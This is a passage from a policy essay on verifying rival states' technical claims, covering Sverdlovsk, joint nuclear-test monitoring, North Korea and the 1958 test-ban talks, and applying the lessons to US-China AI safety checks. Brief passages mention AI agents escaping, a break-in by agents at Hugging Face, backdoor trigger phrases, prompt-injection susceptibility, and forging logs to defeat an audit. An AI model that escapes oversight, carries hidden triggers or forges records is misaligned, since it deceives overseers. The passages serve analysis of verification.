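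The physicians gave a detailed account, which Meselson (1988) sets out in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. They said that a plant near the city had failed to sterilise a 29-ton batch of bone meal properly and had sold it as animal feed from 25 March. Livestock fell ill from 29 March, and people sold the meat privately. Of the 96 people who developed anthrax, 79 had the intestinal form, and 64 of those died. The physicians showed colour photographs of damaged intestines from the autopsies. They also explained why only one child had fallen ill, saying that families saved scarce meat for whoever did the heaviest work and that schools served inspected food.

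Meselson found the account plausible and thought that further cooperation might remove any reasonable doubt that the outbreak was natural. But on one visit he told the U.S. Embassy in Moscow that a plausible explanation was not necessarily a truthful one. He also had reason to distrust his own government, which kept most of its evidence secret and had accused the Soviet side, on evidence he considered discredited, of using toxin weapons in Asia.

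American intelligence remained unconvinced. *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memo of 13 April 1988, listed the doubts of Einsel, a national intelligence officer. About two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case, which looked more like an accident near a workplace than a bad batch of food. The Soviet Union normally recorded about 17 cases of intestinal anthrax a year. Einsel also suspected that the visit's organisers wanted to discredit the American accusations.

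Meselson kept asking to visit the city and finally got there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team worked from other evidence, including an official list of the dead used to compensate their families, names on gravestones, pathologists' notes, and interviews with survivors and relatives.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, then worked out where 66 of the victims had been in the first week of April. Sixty of them had lived or worked in a strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19. Five who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reserve training at an army base inside the strip, beginning on Monday 2 April. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Local airport records showed that the wind blew along this line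 for most of 2 April but very seldom during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after 2 April. Bad meat could not have caused a pattern that matched the wind, so the spores must have escaped from the compound on 2 April.

The Harvard Crimson's *Meselson Ventures to Russia* reported in 1993 that pathologists had also found the bacteria in lymph nodes that drain the lungs. Lev Grinberg, one of the Russian doctors who examined the bodies, had secretly preserved evidence since 1979.

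President Boris Yeltsin had already said in 1992 that military work caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but the map of victims was better evidence, since he gave no details and the chairman of his own disarmament committee publicly doubted his statement.

Both sides in the old argument had been partly wrong. The Soviet physicians were wrong about the cause, but their total of 64 deaths was close to the true figure of at least 66. The US Defense Intelligence Agency identified the cause correctly but thought that the compound had released up to ten kilograms of spores, while Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. The agency had also repeated reports of hundreds of deaths. Nobody has explained why an airborne release affected no one under 24, which was one of Einsel's clues.

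The Americans who listened in 1988 heard only the symptoms, totals and chain of causes that the Soviet speakers had selected. They had no list of where each patient had been each day. With that list and the airport's weather records, which an American archive held, they could have tested the Soviet story without relying on the speakers' word. Meselson later said that people can make even a crazy story plausible "by the way you design it".

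It remains unclear which of the physicians were lying. Olga Yampolskaya treated patients in 1979, took part in the Moscow meeting and later co-wrote the 1994 study with Meselson. She may have believed the official account at first, or she may have had no choice. Hoffman's documents are clearer about the government. In December 1989, two months after a leading Soviet weapons scientist defected to Britain, officials decided to keep blaming natural causes. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed a little more openness, but it backed down after Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange with the Americans would contradict earlier Soviet denials. PBS reported that the Soviet weapons programme continued throughout the years of argument.

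### Measuring explosions together

While Meselson was hearing about tainted meat in Moscow in August 1986, other Americans were running their own instruments in Soviet Kazakhstan. On 28 May, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that allowed American seismologists to set up three stations near the main Soviet nuclear test site and provided for stations near the American site in Nevada. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), a leading Soviet scientist told reporters that the aim was to persuade sceptics that outsiders could check compliance with a ban on nuclear tests.

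Berger, Brune and colleagues (1987) recount in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that the first station opened on 9 July near the town of Karkaralinsk. The team placed sensitive seismometers on granite at the surface and at the bottom of holes up to 100 metres deep, where wind and traffic cause less noise. Twelve days later the station recorded an earthquake 626 kilometres away. Soviet staff lived at the stations, and Americans worked from a base in Karkaralinsk. The two sides also planned an unprecedented computer network linking the sites with Moscow, California and Washington, according to NRDC (1986).

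At first the stations were useful for measuring the ground, because the Soviet Union had suspended nuclear tests and there were none to record. An explosion sends out weaker signals where the rock absorbs more of the energy, and the rock under Kazakhstan seemed to absorb less than the rock under Nevada. An American who applied the Nevada scale to a Soviet test would therefore overestimate its size. This mattered because the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and American officials suspected that some Soviet tests were larger. Better data about the rock could support or weaken that suspicion.

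Measurements sometimes cleared Moscow of suspicion. On 1 August 1986 the ground shook near Novaya Zemlya, another Soviet test area, where earthquakes are rare. Recordings from nearby stations were not enough to identify the cause, but Smith reported in *Geosciences* that recordings from distant stations showed it was an earthquake.

Neither government had ratified the 1974 treaty, largely because they disagreed about how to check compliance. The United States wanted to lower a cable into the ground near each bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed it, a method known as CORRTEX. The Soviet Union preferred seismic readings, which do not require foreigners at the test site. In December 1987, the two governments agreed to a more ambitious project, the Joint Verification Experiment, which would try the methods side by side. Each country would explode a bomb of 100 to 150 kilotons while specialists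 from both measured it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in September. In June, 34 American technicians were already there preparing. They brought their own drilling rig so they did not have to rely on a hole the Soviets had drilled. The American test cost $25 million, more than the cheapest ordinary tests but far less than the most expensive. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* credits the experiment with making agreement possible on the verification rules of the treaty, which entered into force in 1990.

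The experiment was a limited test of Soviet honesty, because each host announced its explosion and prepared for guests, and nobody could tell from one explosion whether every earlier test had stayed under the limit. However, an explosion of known size let seismologists correct their scale for other tests at that site. Most importantly, each delegation made its own measurements at both sites. The Soviet scientists were as suspicious of the Americans as the Americans were of them, and this let both sides check what their hosts told them.

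The Soviet government let foreigners measure its nuclear tests but lied to them about its biological weapons. It did so partly because an accurate yield could help it rebut an accusation, while an accurate map of anthrax cases would have confirmed one. A government's honesty on one subject is not enough reason to believe it on another.

### North Korea and Hecker's visits

Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever* reported that Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, waited nervously in the Nevada control room with seven Soviet nuclear scientists in 1988. Years later, North Korea chose him more often than any other American scientist to see its nuclear work.

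The outside world already knew that Pyongyang's declarations could be false. In 1992 North Korea told international inspectors that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, a material used in nuclear bombs, in one operation two years earlier. The inspectors analysed samples from the plant and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times. When they asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused.

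The crisis that followed ended with the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors, which would be harder to use for weapons, and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to watch the freeze and some 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs.

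The freeze covered only what inspectors could see there. By 2002 American intelligence agencies believed that North Korea was secretly acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. That October James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, raised this in Pyongyang. Kelly's delegation understood its hosts to be admitting the programme, but North Korea later denied admitting it. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

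Hecker visited Yongbyon in January 2004 with a small unofficial group. His hosts wanted him to believe that they now had a nuclear deterrent. They showed him the empty pool that had held the fuel rods and let him hold a sealed jar containing about 200 grams of metal that they called plutonium. It felt heavy and slightly warm, as plutonium would. Hecker told a Senate committee that month that the evidence was consistent with the claim but he could not be sure without instruments. He also told his hosts that nothing he had seen showed they could build a bomb.

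On the same trip a senior diplomat, Kim Gye Gwan, told the visitors that North Korea had no programme for enriching uranium to weapons grade, and no equipment or scientists for one. Hecker had no way to test that claim. In November 2010 his hosts showed him a new hall at Yongbyon that they said held 2,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. He saw them only through windows from above and could not confirm that they were running. But he concluded that nobody could have built such a plant in the year and a half his hosts claimed without earlier work elsewhere. Kim's denial was therefore almost certainly false, whereas the 2006 nuclear test made clear that the plutonium claim, which Hecker could partly check, was true.

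In his 2023 book *Hinge Points*, Hecker argues that Washington repeatedly made things worse by misjudging technical risks. His main example is 2002, when a uranium plant was still years from producing a bomb, while the plutonium at Yongbyon was ready to use and under inspection. President George W. Bush's administration responded to the uranium threat by ending the Agreed Framework, which removed the limits on the plutonium. Hecker accepts that North Korea was pursuing diplomacy and weapons at the same time, but thinks the United States could have confronted it over uranium while keeping the plutonium freeze.

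Critics of this view argue that if North Korea was violating the agreement's purpose while taking the oil, continuing the shipments would have rewarded the cheating and encouraged others to do the same. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, wanted to end the agreement and welcomed the uranium evidence as a reason to do so. Critics also doubt that Pyongyang ever intended to disarm, in which case diplomacy could only have delayed its weapons. A visitor who sees only what his hosts choose to show him may also overestimate their willingness to make a deal.

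The uranium enrichment hall that North Korea revealed in 2010 supports the critics' view of its intentions. It also shows that the sceptics who feared official exaggeration were partly wrong, although American intelligence had become less certain about the uranium programme by 2007. But Hecker has the stronger argument about plutonium, because inspectors were watching the fuel rods and North Korea used the material soon after they left. Keeping inspectors there was valuable even if American officials did not trust North Korea. Both sides are guessing about whether a longer freeze would have led to disarmament.

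### What a denial and a test are worth

A hypothetical example shows why measurements count for much more than assurances. Suppose American officials notice strange traffic from a Chinese AI laboratory's network and put the chance that the laboratory is hiding an escaped agent at 30 per cent. They ask the laboratory's engineers, who deny it.

The value of the denial depends on how likely the engineers would be to issue it if something had happened and if nothing had. Suppose that if nothing had happened, they would deny an incident 95 per cent of the time and otherwise decline to comment. If something had happened, they would still deny it 90 per cent of the time, because their government would expect them to. Suppose also that the laboratory is hiding something in 300 of 1,000 such episodes. It would issue a denial in 270 of those, and in 665 of the 700 where nothing happened. Of the 935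 denials, 270 would be false, or about 29 per cent. The denial therefore lowers the chance that the laboratory is hiding something only from 30 per cent to about 29, so the officials learn almost nothing from it.

Suppose both sides agree on a test in which a joint team compares the laboratory's activity logs for that night with copies kept by an outside cloud company. A laboratory with nothing to hide passes 95 per cent of the time and otherwise fails because of lost files. One with something to hide would have to forge two matching sets of logs, and succeeds 20 per cent of the time. So 54 of the 270 false denials pass, along with about 632 of the 665 true ones. If the laboratory passes, the chance of concealment falls to 54 in 686, or about 8 per cent.

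| What the officials learn after the denial | Episodes with a hidden incident | Episodes with no incident | Chance of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 270 | 665 | 29% |
| The laboratory passes the test | 54 | 632 | 8% |
| The laboratory fails the test | 216 | 33 | 87% |
| It passes, but had time to prepare forgeries | 162 | 632 | 20% |

The last row shows the case where advance warning raises a concealer's chance of passing from 20 to 60 per cent. The test then loses most of its value, even though an honest laboratory is as likely to pass as before. Joint teams should therefore agree on a method in public and choose the night or server at short notice.

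Denials are more credible when experts can safely stay silent. Suppose the chance of concealment is 30 per cent, and engineers with nothing to hide would always deny it, while those with something to hide would do so only half the time. A denial would then lower the chance to about 18 per cent. If a government punishes its scientists for silence, even their honest denials become less believable. A second denial from the same ministry adds little, because both speakers are probably under the same instruction.

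The percentages are made up, and real officials would argue over each of them. Those arguments can be useful, because someone who thinks a concealer could pass the log test 60 per cent of the time should be able to explain how, and the engineers can then make that trick harder.

### How independent are China's AI safety bodies?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network through which China takes part in international talks on AI safety, publishes statements and organises meetings but offers little that outsiders could test. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own. At that year's World AI Conference, it repeated safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had made the previous December. DeepSeek, one of the original 17, did not join the second round. Such commitments are closer to the denial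 in the example than to the test.

The association's leaders have close ties to the state. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the association's address and telephone number belong to Tsinghua University, and note that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. One member institution is under the industry ministry and also serves the defence industry. But the computer scientist Andrew Yao has warned in public that humanity could be "eliminated" if it does nothing about AI, an inconvenient message for a government promoting the technology. His warnings are good evidence that he is worried, but they do not show that he would be free to report an accident at a Chinese company.

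Outsiders can check more of Shanghai AI Laboratory's work. In 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, written with Concordia AI, and test results for Chinese and foreign models. It used Inspect, testing software developed by the British government's AI Security Institute. Foreign engineers who know Inspect can follow much of what the laboratory did.

The laboratory's independence is less clear. Graylin and colleagues describe it as a developer of frontier models, a state-supported institute, a commercial operation and a possible judge of its competitors. Its director, Zhou Bowen, presents safety as an engineering problem that developers should work on throughout a model's life. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that a bad result would affect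 a regulator's decision. Even if it reports all its tests honestly, it may therefore know nothing about the most important model.

The word "safety" can also mislead. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and people close to the regulators told Graylin that in practice it means control of information. An official who says that a model has passed its safety assessment may be truthfully reporting that it passed tests for politically forbidden content, while an American may mistake this for a claim about pathogens. Delegates should ask what the testers did rather than rely on the translated term.

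Outsiders can best check what Chinese experts say about a model when its weights are open, because a foreign laboratory can download the model and run its own tests without warning anyone. An evaluation of DeepSeek's open models that CAISI published in September 2025 found that agents built on the most secure of them were about 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but Chinese experts who doubt the result can repeat the test on the same weights.

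Outsiders can also compare Shanghai AI Laboratory's published scores with their own on the same model. Close agreement would be good evidence that its testers are competent, but weaker evidence that they are honest, since anyone could catch a false score for a public model. Similarly, the Soviet Union's seismic stations worked well while its germ laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

Testing a downloaded model also leaves much unknown. The company may run a different version on its own servers, or have a stronger one it has not released. Its developers may have trained the model to misbehave only when given a secret phrase that testers don't know. The weights don't show whether an agent recently escaped. Chinese regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms, but The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that no Chinese rule gives an independent evaluator continuing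 access to a laboratory during training. If Beijing restricted exports of China's best models, foreigners would be unable to do much of the checking they can do now.

When Chinese experts make a claim about a model, American delegates should ask which version the experts tested, who chose it, and whether someone abroad can run the same test. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the claim may still be true, but the delegates should record it in their notes as a Chinese expert's statement and not yet include it in a joint conclusion.

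### What Chinese experts cannot check about American laboratories

Chinese experts have less to work with because the strongest American models are closed. Nobody outside the companies can download the weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. A Chinese engineer can read a company's published safety report but cannot rerun its tests on the model. The engineer also cannot count on CAISI's results, since officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside laboratories with the same access as employees, but no American rule requires this.

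American participants may also be uninformed or forbidden to speak. A CAISI engineer may never have seen a company's unreleased model. A company researcher may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and a lawyer may have removed the interesting part of her talk. China's foreign ministry can also point out that the United States told the United Nations in 2003 about Iraqi biological weapons that did not exist. When the US government accuses Chinese firms of distillation and keeps the evidence private, Chinese scholars have an official conclusion but no data, roughly as Meselson did in 1988.

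China is still more closed than the United States. Hugging Face itself disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. American reporters, courts and rival companies can expose a government's false statement while that government is still in office, whereas the truth about Sverdlovsk came out only as the Soviet Union fell apart. Chinese experts can use all this public material, but it mostly reaches them after something has gone wrong, and they learn little from it about a model that a company is training now.

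One possible remedy is to follow the 1988 experiment, in which each side measured at both sites. An American company could let Chinese testers put a few hundred of their own questions to a released model in a supervised room, which would yield too few answers to be useful for distillation. The testers would learn how that version behaved that day, but they would have to take the company's word that its customers use the same version.

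## What the nuclear test talks show about joint conclusions

In 1958, scientists from rival states agreed in Geneva on a network for policing a nuclear test ban. They signed the finding in good faith, but it failed within months, for reasons that could also affect a joint finding about AI. It is the best-documented joint technical conclusion between rival states.

### What the experts signed in 1958

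President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a way of monitoring a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, at first called this a delaying tactic but accepted in May 1958. The experts' mandate was to study only how to detect violations, not whether to stop testing. The Soviet delegation spent two days trying to widen this mandate, asked for a day's pause and then gave way, according to an inside account by the CIA official Scoville in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*.

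The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent one team under James Fisk, a Bell Laboratories executive. The Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania sent separate delegations, but Scoville recalls that only the Soviet scientists, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, contributed anything of substance. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. He never spoke in the formal sessions, but Jacobson and Stein (1966) write in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that he clearly helped decide the Soviet position. The Americans had only junior diplomats as advisers, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters he foresaw no need for political guidance.

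Tests in the air were fairly easy to detect because they produce sound waves, a radio signal and radioactive dust. An underground test may release none of these, so distant observers have only the shaking of the ground, which resembles an earthquake. The best clue for telling the two apart was the direction in which the ground first moved at each seismic station. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake the ground at some stations usually moves towards the source first. The Western scientists had measured this first movement for only one deep underground nuclear explosion, the Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957, which had a force of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT).

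The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 monitoring stations. Western scientists calculated that these would identify only 5 per cent of one-kiloton underground explosions and half of those of five kilotons. Two Americans, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, worked out that identifying 90 per cent at one kiloton would take about 650 stations. Fedorov made clear that this was unacceptable. The British physicist William Penney then presented a plan designed for five-kiloton explosions, and on 11 August the two sides agreed to recommend a version of it.

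The final design had 160 to 170 posts on land and about 10 on ships. The experts expected it to detect and identify explosions as small as one kiloton in the air or the open ocean. It would recognise about 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton underground explosion, but very few of those equivalent to one kiloton. That would leave 20 to 100 suspicious events a year at around five kilotons, and only a site visit could prove that one of them was a test.

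The experts announced that a "workable and effective" system was technically feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations". Those words combined two judgements. A seismologist can estimate how many small tests a network would miss, but how many a country can safely miss depends on what a rival could learn from them and how much risk the country will accept. The US government had not decided how many it could safely miss. When the physicist Hans Bethe briefed the National Security Council in April, the Council spent about forty minutes on a ban's military effects and five on detection. In August, Fisk tried to find out whether Washington considered the risk of Penney's plan acceptable, but got no answer.

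He also suggested that the report describe all three plans with their strengths and weaknesses, which would have left the choice to governments, but Fedorov insisted on a single plan. A single plan committed both sides further, and the day after the conference ended Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty "on the basis of the experts' report".

### How new data undid the finding

Diplomats from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating on 31 October 1958. In the weeks before, the United States had carried out a final series of tests, Hardtack II, which included two useful underground explosions, Logan (5 kilotons) and Blanca (about 20 kilotons).

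Data from the new explosions showed that American seismologists had overestimated the strength of Rainier's signal. Seven stations that had recorded Rainier gave unusually high readings for the new explosions compared with other stations. Three more within the same distance had not picked up Rainier at all, and the seismologists had left them out of their average, so the old figure came only from places where the signal was strong. They lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. They also concluded that the first movement had to be three times as strong as the background noise, not twice, for its direction to be read reliably. If noise hides the initial push, a seismologist may take the pull that follows for the start and mistake a bomb for an earthquake.

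Both changes increased the number of false suspects. If 1,000 earthquakes a year are as strong as a five-kiloton explosion and the network recognises 90 per cent of them, 100 suspicious events remain, which is the top of the experts' range. If the explosion's signal is really weaker, the network can also mistake smaller earthquakes for it, and these are much more common. According to the historian Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the American revision raised the number of earthquakes comparable to a one-kiloton explosion from 10,000 to 25,000 a year. The same proportional increase at five kilotons would give 2,500 earthquakes, and a network that still recognised 90 per cent would leave 250 suspects. If it recognised only 40 per cent because the first movement was harder to read, it would leave 1,500.

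The 40 per cent is an assumption, but 1,500 was the actual estimate of a panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner, which the White House appointed in December 1958 to look for ways of repairing the network. Jacobson and Stein reproduce its figures for earthquakes that the network could not tell from explosions:

| Estimate, worldwide on land, per year | 5 kilotons and above | 10 kilotons and above | 20 kilotons and above |
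|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts, August 1958 | 20–100 | not given | not given |
| Same network, using Hardtack II data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Improved network, using Hardtack II data | 300 | 40 | 15 |

The main proposed improvement was to put about 100 seismometers at each station instead of 10. According to the State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, this would make the signal 1.5 to 2.5 times clearer against the noise, enough to make up for the stricter rule on first movement. The panel also suggested filling the gaps in earthquake regions with unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart. The new data had therefore made a test ban harder, but not impossible, to police.

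American negotiators presented the data in January 1959. The order of events in Washington gives some reason to doubt the Soviet suspicion that the data were a pretext. The government scientists who first analysed the data in November thought the change was within experimental error, and the problem looked serious only after further review.

### A bomb in a big hole

The physicist Edward Teller opposed a test ban and asked colleagues to find ways to hide tests from the Geneva network. They considered setting off bombs inside a mountain and in a container that expanded like a lung. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, found a better method, called decoupling. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is so much lower that the rock springs back instead of breaking. Latter calculated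 that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300. A ten-kiloton test would then look like an explosion of about 33 tons, far below anything the network could identify.

The cavity for such a test would have to be about 110 metres across and 900 metres underground, which many scientists thought impractical. Bethe had told the 1958 conference that no cavity could muffle an explosion in this way. He supported a test ban, but he accepted Latter's argument in January 1959 and later had to present it to the Soviet scientists. He was arguing against his own political preference, which is good evidence that the theory was sound.

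The American government kept the decoupling theory secret for most of 1959, partly to avoid teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. The Berkner panel mentioned only that decoupling could weaken a signal by "a factor of ten or more", although Latter's estimate was 300 and Bethe's was 700. Anyone who relied on the published figure would have thought the network much harder to fool than the panel's own members did. The secrecy also distorted the American debate, because opponents of a ban had to argue from the Hardtack data even though decoupling worried them more.

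### The split report of December 1959

The Soviet Union finally agreed to another round of talks between scientists, and Technical Working Group 2 met 21 times between late November and 18 December 1959. The Americans wanted to recalculate what the 1958 network could do. Fedorov refused because he treated the 1958 report as binding.

He first attacked the instruments, arguing that American stations had used a seismograph that did not match the one the experts had recommended. He told the Americans that the Bible was open to many interpretations but that the joint report was not. The scientists then discovered that the report's Russian and English versions specified different instruments. The Americans had a seismograph built to the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma on 9 December beside one of their own. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the Soviet version was clearly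 worse at showing the first movement. The Soviet scientists did not change their position.

The two sides also disagreed about how to convert an explosion's force into a magnitude. If Y is the force in kilotons and M the magnitude, the formulas were:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For one kiloton, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet scientists 4.2. The Soviet scientists got their formula partly by leaving out data. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, rejected two California stations with very low readings. He also rejected every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, because he considered readings at those distances unreliable. The American statistician John Tukey replied that most statisticians would find this procedure very peculiar.

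The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year could resemble a one-kiloton test, while the Soviet scientists concluded that 3,000 could. The 0.55 gap between their magnitude formulas probably explains only part of this difference. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962), American and British experts expected to detect about 125 shallow events a year in the Soviet Union down to a magnitude of about 4.75, and 1,000 down to 3.75, an eightfold increase for one unit of magnitude. At that rate, a gap of 0.55 would roughly triple the number. The rest of the difference must come from how the two sides counted small earthquakes. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist on the American team, told Congress in 1960 that good records of these existed only for California and New Zealand.

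The disagreement was also smaller for larger explosions, with the two formulas giving magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07 at 20 kilotons. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning only underground tests that produced a magnitude of 4.75 or more. This avoided much of the scientific disagreement but left the smaller tests to be dealt with separately.

The working group could not agree on a common report. It produced a short procedural text with four annexes. One was an agreed annex on better instruments, and in the other three the American, British and Soviet scientists gave their separate views. The British mostly sided with the Americans but disagreed with them about magnitudes and the number of earthquakes.

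### Were the Soviet scientists dishonest?

In 1962 the political scientist Robert Gilpin blamed the Soviet scientists for the failure and accused them of "specious scientific arguments". The strongest evidence for this is the December 1959 *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone*, in which Brown, one of the American scientists, reported that the Soviet scientists accepted the large decoupling factor in private and denied it in the formal sessions. Their proposed rules for choosing sites to inspect would also have classed every underground Hardtack explosion as an earthquake.

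Brown was not neutral. In the same message he urged Washington to resume small underground tests and said it was unlikely to have "as good a peg" for that policy again. But Fisk and Panofsky raised a similar objection to the inspection rules, and anyone could check Brown's claim by applying the rules to the recorded explosions.

Barth finds no evidence in the official transcripts that the Soviet scientists didn't believe their own arguments. He points out that all the American scientists at the meeting defended the American interpretation and all the Soviet scientists attacked it, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. That pattern does not prove that both sides were equally biased, because the members of one side would also have agreed if that side was right. However, the data were poor enough for a scientist to choose a convenient method without knowingly saying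 anything false.

Later measurements embarrassed the Americans too. By 1962 their research programme, Vela, had lowered the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes of magnitude 4.75 or more from about 100 a year to 40, and of magnitude 4 or more from 600 to 170. The old estimates came from records made in 1932 and 1936. Brown had also reported preliminary calculations by Bethe, Soviet scientists and others suggesting that a bomb in granite might produce a signal several times weaker than one in Nevada's volcanic rock, but measurements showed that the granite signal was about twice as strong.

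The American scientists were right that the 1958 finding was too optimistic, and the Soviet scientists were right that detection would improve. Neither outcome excuses leaving out inconvenient stations in 1959, but the corrections show how little anyone knew at the time.

### Inspections and the 1963 treaty

The remaining dispute was about how many suspicious sites foreigners could visit each year. According to *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, the final Soviet offer was three inspections, while the United States first asked for 10 to 20 and came down to seven.

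Scientists could estimate what each number of inspections would achieve. If a country hid five tests among 170 earthquakes a year and inspectors chose sites at random, seven inspections would give them about a 19 per cent chance of visiting at least one test site, and three would give them about 8 per cent. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, but they might still find nothing, because seismologists could often locate an event only to within 2,000 square kilometres, according to Brown. Bethe calculated that searching such an area by drilling alone would take fifty thousand years.

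Whether a 19 per cent chance of inspection would deter cheating was a political question, and so was whether the extra visits were worth the danger of spying. Many American scientists in the 1959 group had already concluded that the number of inspections was essentially a political matter, which was also the Soviet view. But Washington could not easily present it that way while telling the public that a ban depended on adequate control.

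In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could watch for most such tests from outside the others' territory, so the treaty needed neither foreign stations nor inspections. It left out underground tests, which had occupied the scientists most. The nuclear states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor them as well as negotiators had wanted in 1963.

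Better science might not have produced a full ban, because powerful people in both countries wanted to keep testing. Jacobson and Stein conclude that arms control questions are "preeminently political and diplomatic, not technical". Still, the uncertainty about small explosions gave opponents of a full ban a respectable argument.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts on Sweden's initiative. Its members were mostly government seismologists from both blocs and from neutral countries. They had to design a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data. But their mandate kept them from judging whether such a system would be good enough to police a ban, which was the question Fisk had not been able to get Washington to answer.

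The group also tested its work in three trials. In 1984 stations in dozens of countries exchanged basic measurements, such as signal arrival times. The second trial, in 1991, used much fuller recordings, and the third, which began in 1995, became the prototype for a permanent network. If a station sent poor data, or two centres located the same earthquake in different places, the scientists could correct the method before any government had to rely on it.

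Diplomats used the group's design when they negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations, of which 170 are seismic. The others detect sound in the air and the oceans or collect radioactive particles and gases.

The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, when approval needed 67. Opponents doubted that inspectors could catch small or muffled tests and that the United States could maintain its weapons without testing. Partisan politics also mattered. Michael Lubell, public affairs director of the American Physical Society, complained that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Jesse Helms, had refused to hold hearings for more than two years, and that the White House had neglected Republicans who might have supported the treaty.

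The treaty cannot enter into force without American ratification, but the signatory states kept building the network through a commission in Vienna. In 2006, the partly complete network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, which was smaller than a kiloton. A committee of the US National Academies had concluded in 2002 that, with the complete network working, nobody could be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons, even in a cavity. A second committee found in 2012 that detection had improved further. Neither committee recommended for or against ratification.

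The Group of Scientific Experts succeeded partly because, unlike the 1958 experts, it had twenty years, far more recordings and no treaty that depended on its report. For most of that time its work also threatened nobody, because no full ban was close. The network survived the Senate vote because other governments wanted the data and were willing to pay. A careful report could not have guaranteed that, but because the group had separated the design of the network from the decision to ban tests, its members still had something useful after the vote.

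### Rules for writing a joint finding

The 1958 report admitted limitations, but its range of 20 to 100 suspicious events was calculated as if the Rainier test was typical, and left out the much larger uncertainty about whether it was. A joint finding should therefore give the number of measurements behind each estimate and the conditions in which the scientists made them. Readers who knew that the underground figures rested on one explosion in one kind of rock would have been less surprised by a fifteenfold correction.

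The experts should also list the results that would change their minds. In August 1958 seismologists could have named the obvious ones: results from more underground explosions, from explosions in other kinds of rock, and from a practical test of muffling an explosion. If the report had promised a recalculation after the next underground tests, the January data would have looked like part of the plan, though a suspicious government might still have objected. Each side should also receive the other's raw records early. In 1959 the Americans handed over one important recording only on 14 December, four days before the meetings ended.

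Revision is hard to arrange. To deal with new technology, Jacobson and Stein consider letting a panel of scientists change the control system, having governments review it at fixed times, or leaving each country to improve its own monitoring. They doubt that a state would give scientists such power, since a treaty that began with 20 inspections a year might later require several hundred. They also describe periodic review as little more than renegotiation.

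In March 1959 the two sides accepted a clause providing for a review two years after the treaty came into force, which was too late to help while they were still negotiating. A better arrangement would take effect when the experts sign their joint conclusions. Scientists should be free to change their estimate of what a test can detect, while the number of inspections and other duties stay the same until governments agree to change them. Politicians would then have less reason to stop their scientists from accepting a new measurement.

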